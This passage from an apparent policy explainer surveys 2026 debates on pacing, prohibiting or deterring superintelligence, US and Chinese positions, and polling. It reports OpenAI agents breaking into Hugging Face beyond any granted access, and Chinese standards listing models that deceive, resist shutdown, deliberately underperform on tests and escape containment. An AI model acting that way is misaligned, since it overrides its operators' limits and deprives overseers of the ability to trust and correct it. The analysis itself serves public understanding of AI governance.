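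He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models are capable enough to learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, with government help because such agreements may break competition law. Third, there would be an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that it could be verified.

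In the November essay, Amodei turned this into proposals for US legislation. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists them as risk assessments that also cover training and internal use, mandatory testing by public agencies or licensed outsiders, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and a power to block training or release when a model's abilities pass a threshold and its safeguards have not improved to match.

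The waiting period is the most concrete proposal. A company that had trained a more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop future models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, he compares the delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. In his comparison, the delay would keep a self-reinforcing process from running away and give people time to study the new model. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, which exempts safety research, and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

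If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, even if training took no time. With 60 days the maximum is six, and with 14 days it is 26. The rule does not limit how much better each generation may be, so a year could still bring several large advances. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI makes the related argument that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

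Amodei also wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI. He would block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres, and act against distillation, in which a developer cheaply trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Talks would start with a narrow measure, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might progress to a shared limit on the speed of AI self-improvement.

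It is hard to ask a rival to slow down while also working to keep it behind. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy writer Aditya Sinha makes this point with a mathematical model of a race between a leader and a laggard, from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The outcome depends on the size of the gap, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control and the players' uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Sinha thinks Amodei expects the last outcome and wants export controls to prevent it. In the model, though, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and taking away its chips does not stop it. China's state-backed Global Times, quoted in The Straits Times'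 *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, called the September essay a "Cold War playbook", which suggests that the chip controls came across more clearly than the warning.

The best reply is that American companies need a lead to be careful. Amodei estimates that their models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if it set American research back by the full 90 days. Export controls are meant to make up for the loss. This plan is coherent for the United States, but it gives China little reason to join.

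Verification is a problem even if both sides want a deal. Sinha notes that a satellite can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre where an AI is training its successor from one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators working inside AI companies could tell the difference. Amodei cites bank examiners, who work inside banks, as a precedent, but Sinha points out that the supervising authority employs those examiners, while Anthropic invites its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that companies have so far not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

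### Building it with safeguards

Leading companies mostly keep building models and try to make each one safe enough. Their alignment research includes improving training and trying to understand how models work internally. They also test models for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks describing what they will do if they find them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls the promises in these frameworks "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until specified protections work.

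Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, admits that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He defends them as first versions to be tried and revised, like software, because the research needed to justify them well could easily take decades.

Amodei adds a reason for cautious people to build AI. He thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed and depends mostly on developers' choices. A careful company can publish its safety methods and use its reputation to attract staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Scher and colleagues note that he has elsewhere put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. They think a risk that large is a reason to stop everyone, while he thinks good work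 can reduce it. His argument also depends on others building AI if Anthropic does not, which a working treaty would prevent.

A company that promises to pause development also decides whether the promise applies, as OpenAI's July incident showed. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" level in its own safety policy. Nolan reports that several outside experts believe the Hugging Face break-in may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. The company may have acted responsibly. It shut down and encrypted the research prototype involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause its own model training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that a handful of companies racing for customers and investment should not be left to police themselves, and notes that Anthropic was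 winning that race when its chief executive proposed new rules for it.

Anthropic has asked for laws. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from June 2026 under which outsiders would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and an agency could block or withdraw a model. It would apply to developers that train with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish risk reports at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The draft treaty would forbid all training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the framework's compute threshold.

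The bill that Anthropic then promoted in Congress gave the government less power to act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the Commerce Department could block a release only by persuading a federal judge, and only if the model risked $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but expects the company to keep opposing strong laws in practice. If Anthropic supported a bill that matched the essay, that would be better evidence of its position than another essay would be.

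A legal power to block dangerous models also depends on tests that can identify them. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. An official approval could then make a dangerous model look safe. Supporters of safeguards can reply that imperfect tests still catch some failures. Even thezvi, who considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, thinks safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The disagreement is about whether methods that developers improve by learning from failures will still work on a system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

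### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins with what governments would do if they took superintelligence seriously. A state that got it first might be able to dominate all the others, so its rivals would try to prevent that. The paper calls the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

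The threat would work in stages. A state that discovered a rival's bid for AI dominance could begin with spying and quiet sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, and then attack the data centre itself or nearby power plants. If each side believes the other would do this, neither gains by rushing ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the position of the leading powers. They want states to make deterrence more stable, for example by agreeing on which steps count as escalation and building data centres away from cities. They also want states to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and invest in their own strength in AI.

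MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because the other could still retaliate. A nuclear power could wait until missiles were in the air, but MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, based on what it can learn about a project inside the rival's facilities. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* therefore questions whether the analogy holds.

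Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 20 large AI projects, one of which is dangerous, and that a rival's spies judge each project correctly nine times out of ten. On average, they will flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If the rival attacks every flagged project, about two in three attacks will hit a harmless one. The victim of a mistaken attack could reasonably treat it as an act of war. But a state that waits for better evidence might act too late.

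*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds that capable states would probably threaten sabotage in any case, and that the right measures could stabilise the situation. On this view, if states did not plan deterrence, they would realistically end up improvising it. The original paper also calls a moratorium "aspirational, but not a viable plan". The online critique *Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom* quotes this phrase with some disbelief, since its author thinks the paper's own plan sounds like a hot war. Deterrence and a moratorium could support each other. A treaty with inspectors would give each government better information than its spies could, and the possibility of sabotage might give governments a reason to sign one.

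### Doubting the premise

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that the world needs a special plan for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal", though still important, because they think people can keep control of it as they have of other technologies, and that it will change society over decades.

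Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the slow changes in how people and organisations work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their factories around them. Hospitals, courts and power grids will change even more slowly, since mistakes there can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A very capable system has little power if its operators give it few permissions. They also doubt that AI can greatly surpass trained people at forecasting events or persuading others to act against their own interests, because the limit may be the world's unpredictability or people's resistance rather than human intelligence.

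Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They argue that a system that pursued its task by grabbing resources and ignoring what people obviously meant would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. They recommend resilience, which means strengthening the defences around AI so that society can absorb failures and misuse. Companies and governments already know how to limit permissions, monitor systems and install fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because one failure or abuse at such a developer could then affect everyone.

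Events in 2026 have challenged this argument. AI companies can adopt their own products immediately, without a hospital's caution, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June that models produce most of the code at major AI companies. According to Freedom Bunker, METR, an independent evaluator, found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI's part in the research. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy does not slow this process. The Hugging Face break-in also challenges the argument, because the agents reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, without anyone having granted them that power.

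Narayanan and Kapoor's view can accommodate some of this. They allow for rapid progress in methods, and faster research does not amount to control over the world. The Hugging Face case also helps their view in one respect, as an example of resilience, because the company itself detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the incident to its own test. The case is less reassuring about agents that are much better at hiding, and the sceptics' argument is weakest if such agents arrive before defences improve.

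James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork in Ireland, makes a political objection in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), arguing that talk of superintelligence serves those who build it. If people accept that an all-powerful machine is inevitable, its makers become the indispensable experts on humanity's future, and their wish for investment and light supervision starts to look like a public duty. He argues that such talk also draws attention away from harms that AI companies can be held responsible for now, such as surveillance and the treatment of workers. He wants democratic institutions to treat AI's direction as a choice and to decide what AI is for.

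A claim can be useful to a company and still be true, so O'Sullivan's charge doesn't settle how dangerous superintelligence would be. It also fits some advocates much better than others. A ban would ruin the business plans of the companies he criticises, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. The charge is more persuasive as an explanation of who gets heard. Even if AI companies' warnings are all sincere, their executives still influence which dangers governments discuss and which remedies seem reasonable. Pacing is the most open to this criticism, because today's leading companies would help decide how fast development could go.

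| Position | Feasibility | Timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, but states can track the chips it needs | Stop now, possibly for decades | Governments by treaty, after scientific consensus and public consent |
| Pacing | Safety is achievable with more time, and rivals may accept limits they can verify | Slow down now, while protecting the lead of the US and its allies | Governments and leading companies, with outside evaluators |
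| Building with safeguards | Careful training and testing can make the risk small | Keep building, and stop if a model proves too dangerous | Companies, with regulators taking a larger part |
| Deterrence | States can detect and disable a rival's dangerous project in time | Act before a rival gains a decisive advantage | The most powerful states |
| Scepticism | Ordinary controls can work, and superintelligence may be a misleading idea | Adapt over decades, and deal with present harms now | Regulators, institutions that use AI, and the public |

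## How is the danger described in the United States?

Americans disagree about what the danger from advanced AI is. President Donald Trump worries mainly that another country might win the race to build it. Several people leading that race worry that nobody will be able to control the AI they build. The government's review of new models focuses on their hacking ability. Most voters want AI development to slow down, and they are about as keen for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

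### A race to win

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He spoke less than an hour after the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for "responsible pacing" and more safeguards (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The day before, Trump had written on social media that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*). He treats AI as a source of national power, so he sees slowing down as giving up the American lead over China.

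This reasoning fits dangers that fall on whoever loses a race, but a superintelligence that escaped its American makers' control would threaten the United States as much as China. Trump dismissed that possibility in his speech, saying that the people who now warn that AI will kill everyone are the same ones who predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years, and who promoted what he calls the "Russia hoax". Borenstein traces the 12-year figure to a 2018 UN report on the danger of warming passing 1.5 degrees Celsius, which did not predict that everyone would die.

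Even if a climate forecast failed, that would be little evidence about AI, and the people who warn about AI are not the same group as those who warn about climate change. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Some of the most prominent warnings come from executives who signed an agreement with Trump at the White House a week after the speech.

Trump sounded milder in November. Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as quoted in ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He still opposed any global regulation.

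He expects law enforcement to deal with much of the harm from AI. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he wrote in September, according to Mint, referring to the Department of Justice. In his executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, he told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution may deter a thief who uses AI, but it comes only after the harm and is less useful against an agent that attacks a company nobody told it to attack, as OpenAI's agent did to Hugging Face.

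### Company leaders disagree

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to leave safeguards to the market, and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA saw no need for new regulations. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg and Huang played down the risk of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

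Amodei and Altman warned the UN Security Council about AI on 23 September. Amodei named two global risks, the misuse of AI models and the loss of control over them, according to the Arabic-language news site elbalad.news. He said Anthropic was ready to slow its work as much as necessary to make each new system safe, but that the problem was too big for one company. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman told the Council that people "could lose control of the future to AI".

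Both men also said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Their shared view is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to keep the United States and its allies ahead. His plan would give the lead to a group of countries instead of one, but a country outside the group may see little difference.

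Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to fight off OpenAI's agents. It used a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. American companies set these restrictions to prevent misuse, but in this case they made it harder for a victim to defend itself. The restrictions may still be justified, because they also hinder attackers.

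Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions. He thought the Security Council should help countries share good practice and build their own capacity, because "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Supporters of a ban could use the same reasoning to argue against building it. Amodei and Altman were asking for international action that their own government could veto in the Council.

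Six days later, Trump and the leaders of the main American companies signed a voluntary accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, which describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor examines it independently, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The monitoring covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter computer systems "in unintended ways".

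That last item is a modest form of the danger that Trump had mocked a week earlier. But the accord does not limit the speed of development. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Amodei signed but said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step. Leaders who disagree about whether AI might escape human control could all sign because the accord mostly commits them to checking their own work.

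David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November proposals for new laws "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term means that an industry steers its own regulator, often towards rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. The positions executives took give the charge some plausibility. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the American companies with a clear lead in advanced models, and the heads of all three supported slowing down. Huang, who opposed new rules, sells chips, and a slower industry might buy fewer of them.

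These interests do not show that anyone is insincere, and parts of Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. A compulsory wait before using a new model in research would be hardest on the company with the best model, and Anthropic's proposed framework from June would exempt small developers. Sacks's charge is stronger against the measures aimed at China, because cutting off Chinese companies' access to chips and American models would weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors, whether or not it improved safety.

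### Voluntary review, or a licence?

Trump promises not to restrain AI, but his administration has more influence over the release of new models than his speeches suggest. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports that Trump signed the June order that set up this system less than two weeks after postponing an earlier version. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the draft would have given the government access to new models for 90 days, and the final order cut this to 30. The loudest public objection to the draft was that it would slow American developers in the race with China.

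Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends sensitive government systems, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies and, if it does, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include hospitals, banks and power companies, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their computers before criminals exploit them.

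The order therefore describes the danger mainly in terms of cybersecurity. A model that was unusually good at deceiving its overseers but no better than others at hacking would not meet the threshold. The order also states that it does not authorise any requirement to obtain a licence or permission to release a model.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare in October, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner had made the argument over the summer for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. In July, news reports said the administration had given OpenAI the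 "green light" for a general release. In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

Conner thinks that no single one of these steps created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will treat the next request as an order. The government can then influence which standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public gets it. On the other side of American politics, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached a similar conclusion and described the June order as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

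Calling it a licence raises a legal difficulty. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully require a licence without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A developer could therefore refuse to cooperate and sue, but a lawsuit takes time, and a few weeks off the market can be expensive in such a fast-moving industry. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that companies probably expect resistance to cost them more than compliance.

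Conner's description is persuasive for the summer of 2026, when the government stopped one company's release and delayed another's. But two cases are weak evidence of a lasting system, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to know how officials have handled other models. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the order when Trump signed it, so they may have both feared the consequences of refusing and expected to gain from cooperating.

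Most of these critics object more to the secrecy and lack of legal limits than to the review itself. De Mooy thinks it reasonable for a government to examine powerful models before release. She wants it to publish the thresholds but keep its tests secret, as encryption export rules have done by stating the key lengths they cover. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. He warns that without such limits, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested. Private bargaining between officials and a few large companies also creates many opportunities for regulatory capture, the fault Sacks finds in Amodei's proposals.

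### What voters think

Three national polls from autumn 2026 asked about AI in general, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Two earlier polls asked about superintelligence itself. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, a majority supported its proposed prohibition, and Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 survey.

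| Poll | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026; US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 2026; Americans on Ipsos' KnowledgePanel | How great the risk is that the growth of AI leads to human extinction | 33% "high risk" | The Pulse of NH |
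| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026; 2,051 US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people, and whether to stop AI | Most worry that they will; very few would stop AI completely | CBS News |
| AI Policy Institute/YouGov | September 2023; 1,118 Americans | Whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence | 63% yes | Vox |

The extinction figure is hard to interpret because one person might call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk, while another might use the phrase only for chances above 50%. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). More Democrats (40%) than Republicans (24%) saw a high risk of extinction.

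About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, though people can want this without expecting a disaster. In the poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

CBS found that most Americans want to slow AI down but also think the United States must develop it faster than China. Amodei's plan contains the same tension, so on this point he is closer to public opinion than Trump or those who would halt the most advanced training. The CBS result is compatible with majority support for banning superintelligence, since a person can want better medical software without wanting a machine that outperforms people at everything. The White House's new name for AI will make it harder for pollsters to separate support for useful software from support for superintelligence.

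### Where other countries come in

Other countries appear in the American argument mainly as rivals, allies or customers. The government priorities in the Los Angeles Times report on the AP-NORC poll include the American economy, American workers and competition with China, but not the effects of AI on people elsewhere. VOA's *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI* describes a 2025 executive order that promotes the export of complete packages of American AI technology to "allies and partners". When Trump discussed local opposition to American data centres, he suggested that continued protests might force them overseas, but did not say whether people there would want them.

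There are exceptions, though most are brief. In Shenzhen, Trump said that AI was bringing prosperity to "people all around the globe", and the accord with the companies mentions a positive future for "the American people and the world". Altman and Amodei's warning about concentrated power directly concerns other countries. Kratsios came closest to making an offer when he told the Security Council that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI and spoke of building capacity at home.

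It matters which countries count as partners. In November, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains as part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative. India was the only low- or middle-income country among them, according to ANI's list of participants. Conner also asks whether the government's unpublished framework prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments. Until officials publish it, a health ministry in Nairobi cannot check whether an American developer is allowed to let it test a new model before hospitals use it.

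## How does China describe the danger, and what has it agreed with the United States?

Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under control far more readily than Donald Trump does. But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, and preventing an AI system from escaping human control is only one of the things officials may mean. China and the United States have agreed in writing to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The evidence that they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions comes from an American official's television interview.

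### The vocabulary of control

Chinese officials want AI to be *kekong* (可控), or "controllable". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean technical control, the sense closest to containment.

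A hospital in Chengdu might use an AI model to plan treatments. The authorities have political control if the model never repeats anything the Communist Party has banned. China has national control if the model runs on Chinese chips and software that the United States cannot withhold. Good cybersecurity keeps hackers out. None of this shows that the model would stop when a doctor told it to, or that it would report honestly on what it had done. An official could therefore truthfully call the model controllable even if nobody had tested whether it disobeys or deceives people.

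Officials often pair the word with *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The English translation of Xi Jinping's speech *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) renders it as "secure" in one sentence, "safe" in another and "safety and security" in a third. In the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo notes that in China the word has more often meant public safety and social stability. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document can't tell from the phrase alone whether it refers to losing control of an AI model or to the spread of banned rumours.

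"Loss of control" translates *shikong* (失控), an everyday word that Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car or a spreading fire. It can be used without saying who had control before, so it covers both a model that resists shutdown and a technology that spreads faster than the government can regulate it.

Xi also warned of *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* (内生和衍生风险), officially translated as "inherent and secondary risks". The Chinese words suggest risks that arise from within AI and risks that derive from it. Xi gave no examples, but on this reading a model that deceives its operators because of how it learned would be an inherent risk, and a fraud ring using a model that works as intended would be a secondary one. The distinction resembles the one between model risk and deployment risk, and Arcesati takes it as a hint that Xi might be worried about flaws in the design of models.

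### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the speech on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference, his first keynote at the annual event. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and made four recommendations, on openness, awareness of risk, respect for different cultures, and global governance. On risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always stay under human control. Near the end, he said that because AI was advancing so quickly, countries must keep improving their measures against loss of control.

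According to Arcesati, this is the first time Xi is known to have spoken specifically about losing control of AI. In January he gave a similar warning about future technologies in general at a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen top Communist Party leaders. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes in the same DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. She thinks officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, and have become more interested in it as those models approach the frontier.

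China had raised this idea before. In 2023 its ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi also compared AI to a horse, calling it a fine steed that should gallop with both speed and stability.

Most of the speech was about development. Xi described AI as a new engine of economic growth, encouraged open-source technology and celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization. He did not mention superintelligence or propose a slowdown, a limit on training or a test that new models would have to pass.

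A few sentences after calling for human control, in the same recommendation, he objected to countries that overstretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others. This sounds like a complaint about American chip controls.

### How much the warnings signify

MIRI, the American institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence described earlier, sees such statements as evidence that China is willing to coordinate. Its memo collects public remarks by officials and prominent scientists. The strongest comes from TC260, a committee that writes Chinese technical standards for AI. In September 2026, it warned that a self-accelerating trend in AI, including "recursive self-improvement", might exceed human anticipation and control. It listed disobedience and deception among the risks of models, and discussed reports of models resisting shutdown, deliberately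 doing badly on tests and breaking containment.

These worries are much the same as those in the *International AI Safety Report*, and a committee writing technical guidance has less reason than a diplomat to include them for effect. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the previous edition of the framework was not binding but might preview future standards and possibly regulations. If the new edition has the same status, it does not yet require companies to do anything about recursive self-improvement.

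In September, *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of loss of control and of combining AI with biology. Concordia AI also evaluates models. In May it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. These evaluations give the Chinese government a reason to be concerned, but they can't show how concerned it is.

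Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, left the Shanghai conference with a different impression. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. AI companies generally treated safety as compliance with government rules, which they already found burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. They defined AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work". A company with that goal may not see why it should prepare to contain a system that outperforms people at everything.

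Graylin concludes that the Chinese government is unlikely to take up American proposals about loss of control. He expects it to be more interested in stopping criminals and terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, since both governments already want to prevent this.

His evidence is mostly conversations, often with people he doesn't name, and some of the people he spoke to had an interest in what he reported. Several argued that companies short of computing power cut corners on safety, and that the United States should therefore allow China more chips, which gives them a reason to play down how much safety work Chinese companies do. There is, though, independent written evidence that content control is a priority. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds that standards the cyberspace regulator issued under the name of AI safety match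 the Party's system of information control. HRIC (2026), a report from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research from July 2026 that found that political requirements are increasingly built into technical standards for generative AI.

In a November 2025 report summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, ranked AI risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI a "medium-low" priority because, although extremely severe, it was unlikely to happen soon. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries were a medium priority, as they are less severe but much more likely. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. It also observed that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese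 ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

TC260 sounded more worried ten months later, but it is a different body under a different regulator, so this doesn't show that CAICT has changed its view. CAICT's ranking could also become outdated quickly because it was based on low near-term likelihood, and it predates the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

Triolo attended the same conference as Graylin and was more impressed. He calls Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking", and reports that a leading safety researcher joked that he could have written the remarks himself. Triolo thinks Chinese ideas about safety have developed considerably in a year. Graylin mainly describes companies and regulators, while Triolo mostly covers research institutes, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Graylin agrees that some of those institutes are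 paying more attention to loss of control.

MIRI and Graylin also rely on different kinds of evidence. Official statements show what the leadership wants people at home and abroad to hear, and a warning about runaway AI helps China look responsible to the developing countries Xi was courting. Private conversations show everyday priorities, which may not change for months after a leader's speech. Taken together, the evidence most plausibly means that loss of control has become an official concern in China but not yet a priority for the companies building the models.

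The rules the government imposes on companies would be better evidence than either. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, expects more testing before release and stricter rules on which models companies may publish. But the motive for new rules can be unclear. When China was still discussing export controls on AI, Arcesati could not tell whether it feared misaligned AI or losing valuable technology to foreigners. China had introduced such controls by late October, and Concordia AI's newsletter said they would not end the release of open-weight models.

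### The case for going slowly, and the institutions

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is one of the clearest Chinese advocates of going slowly. He made his case in an interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, excerpted in English in Jin's *Superintelligence development* (2026). Zeng thinks AGI would be a tool, whereas superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and resemble a living thing with its own consciousness. People might not understand many of its thoughts and actions, which would make it harder to control. Its abilities could also turn even a slight mismatch between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

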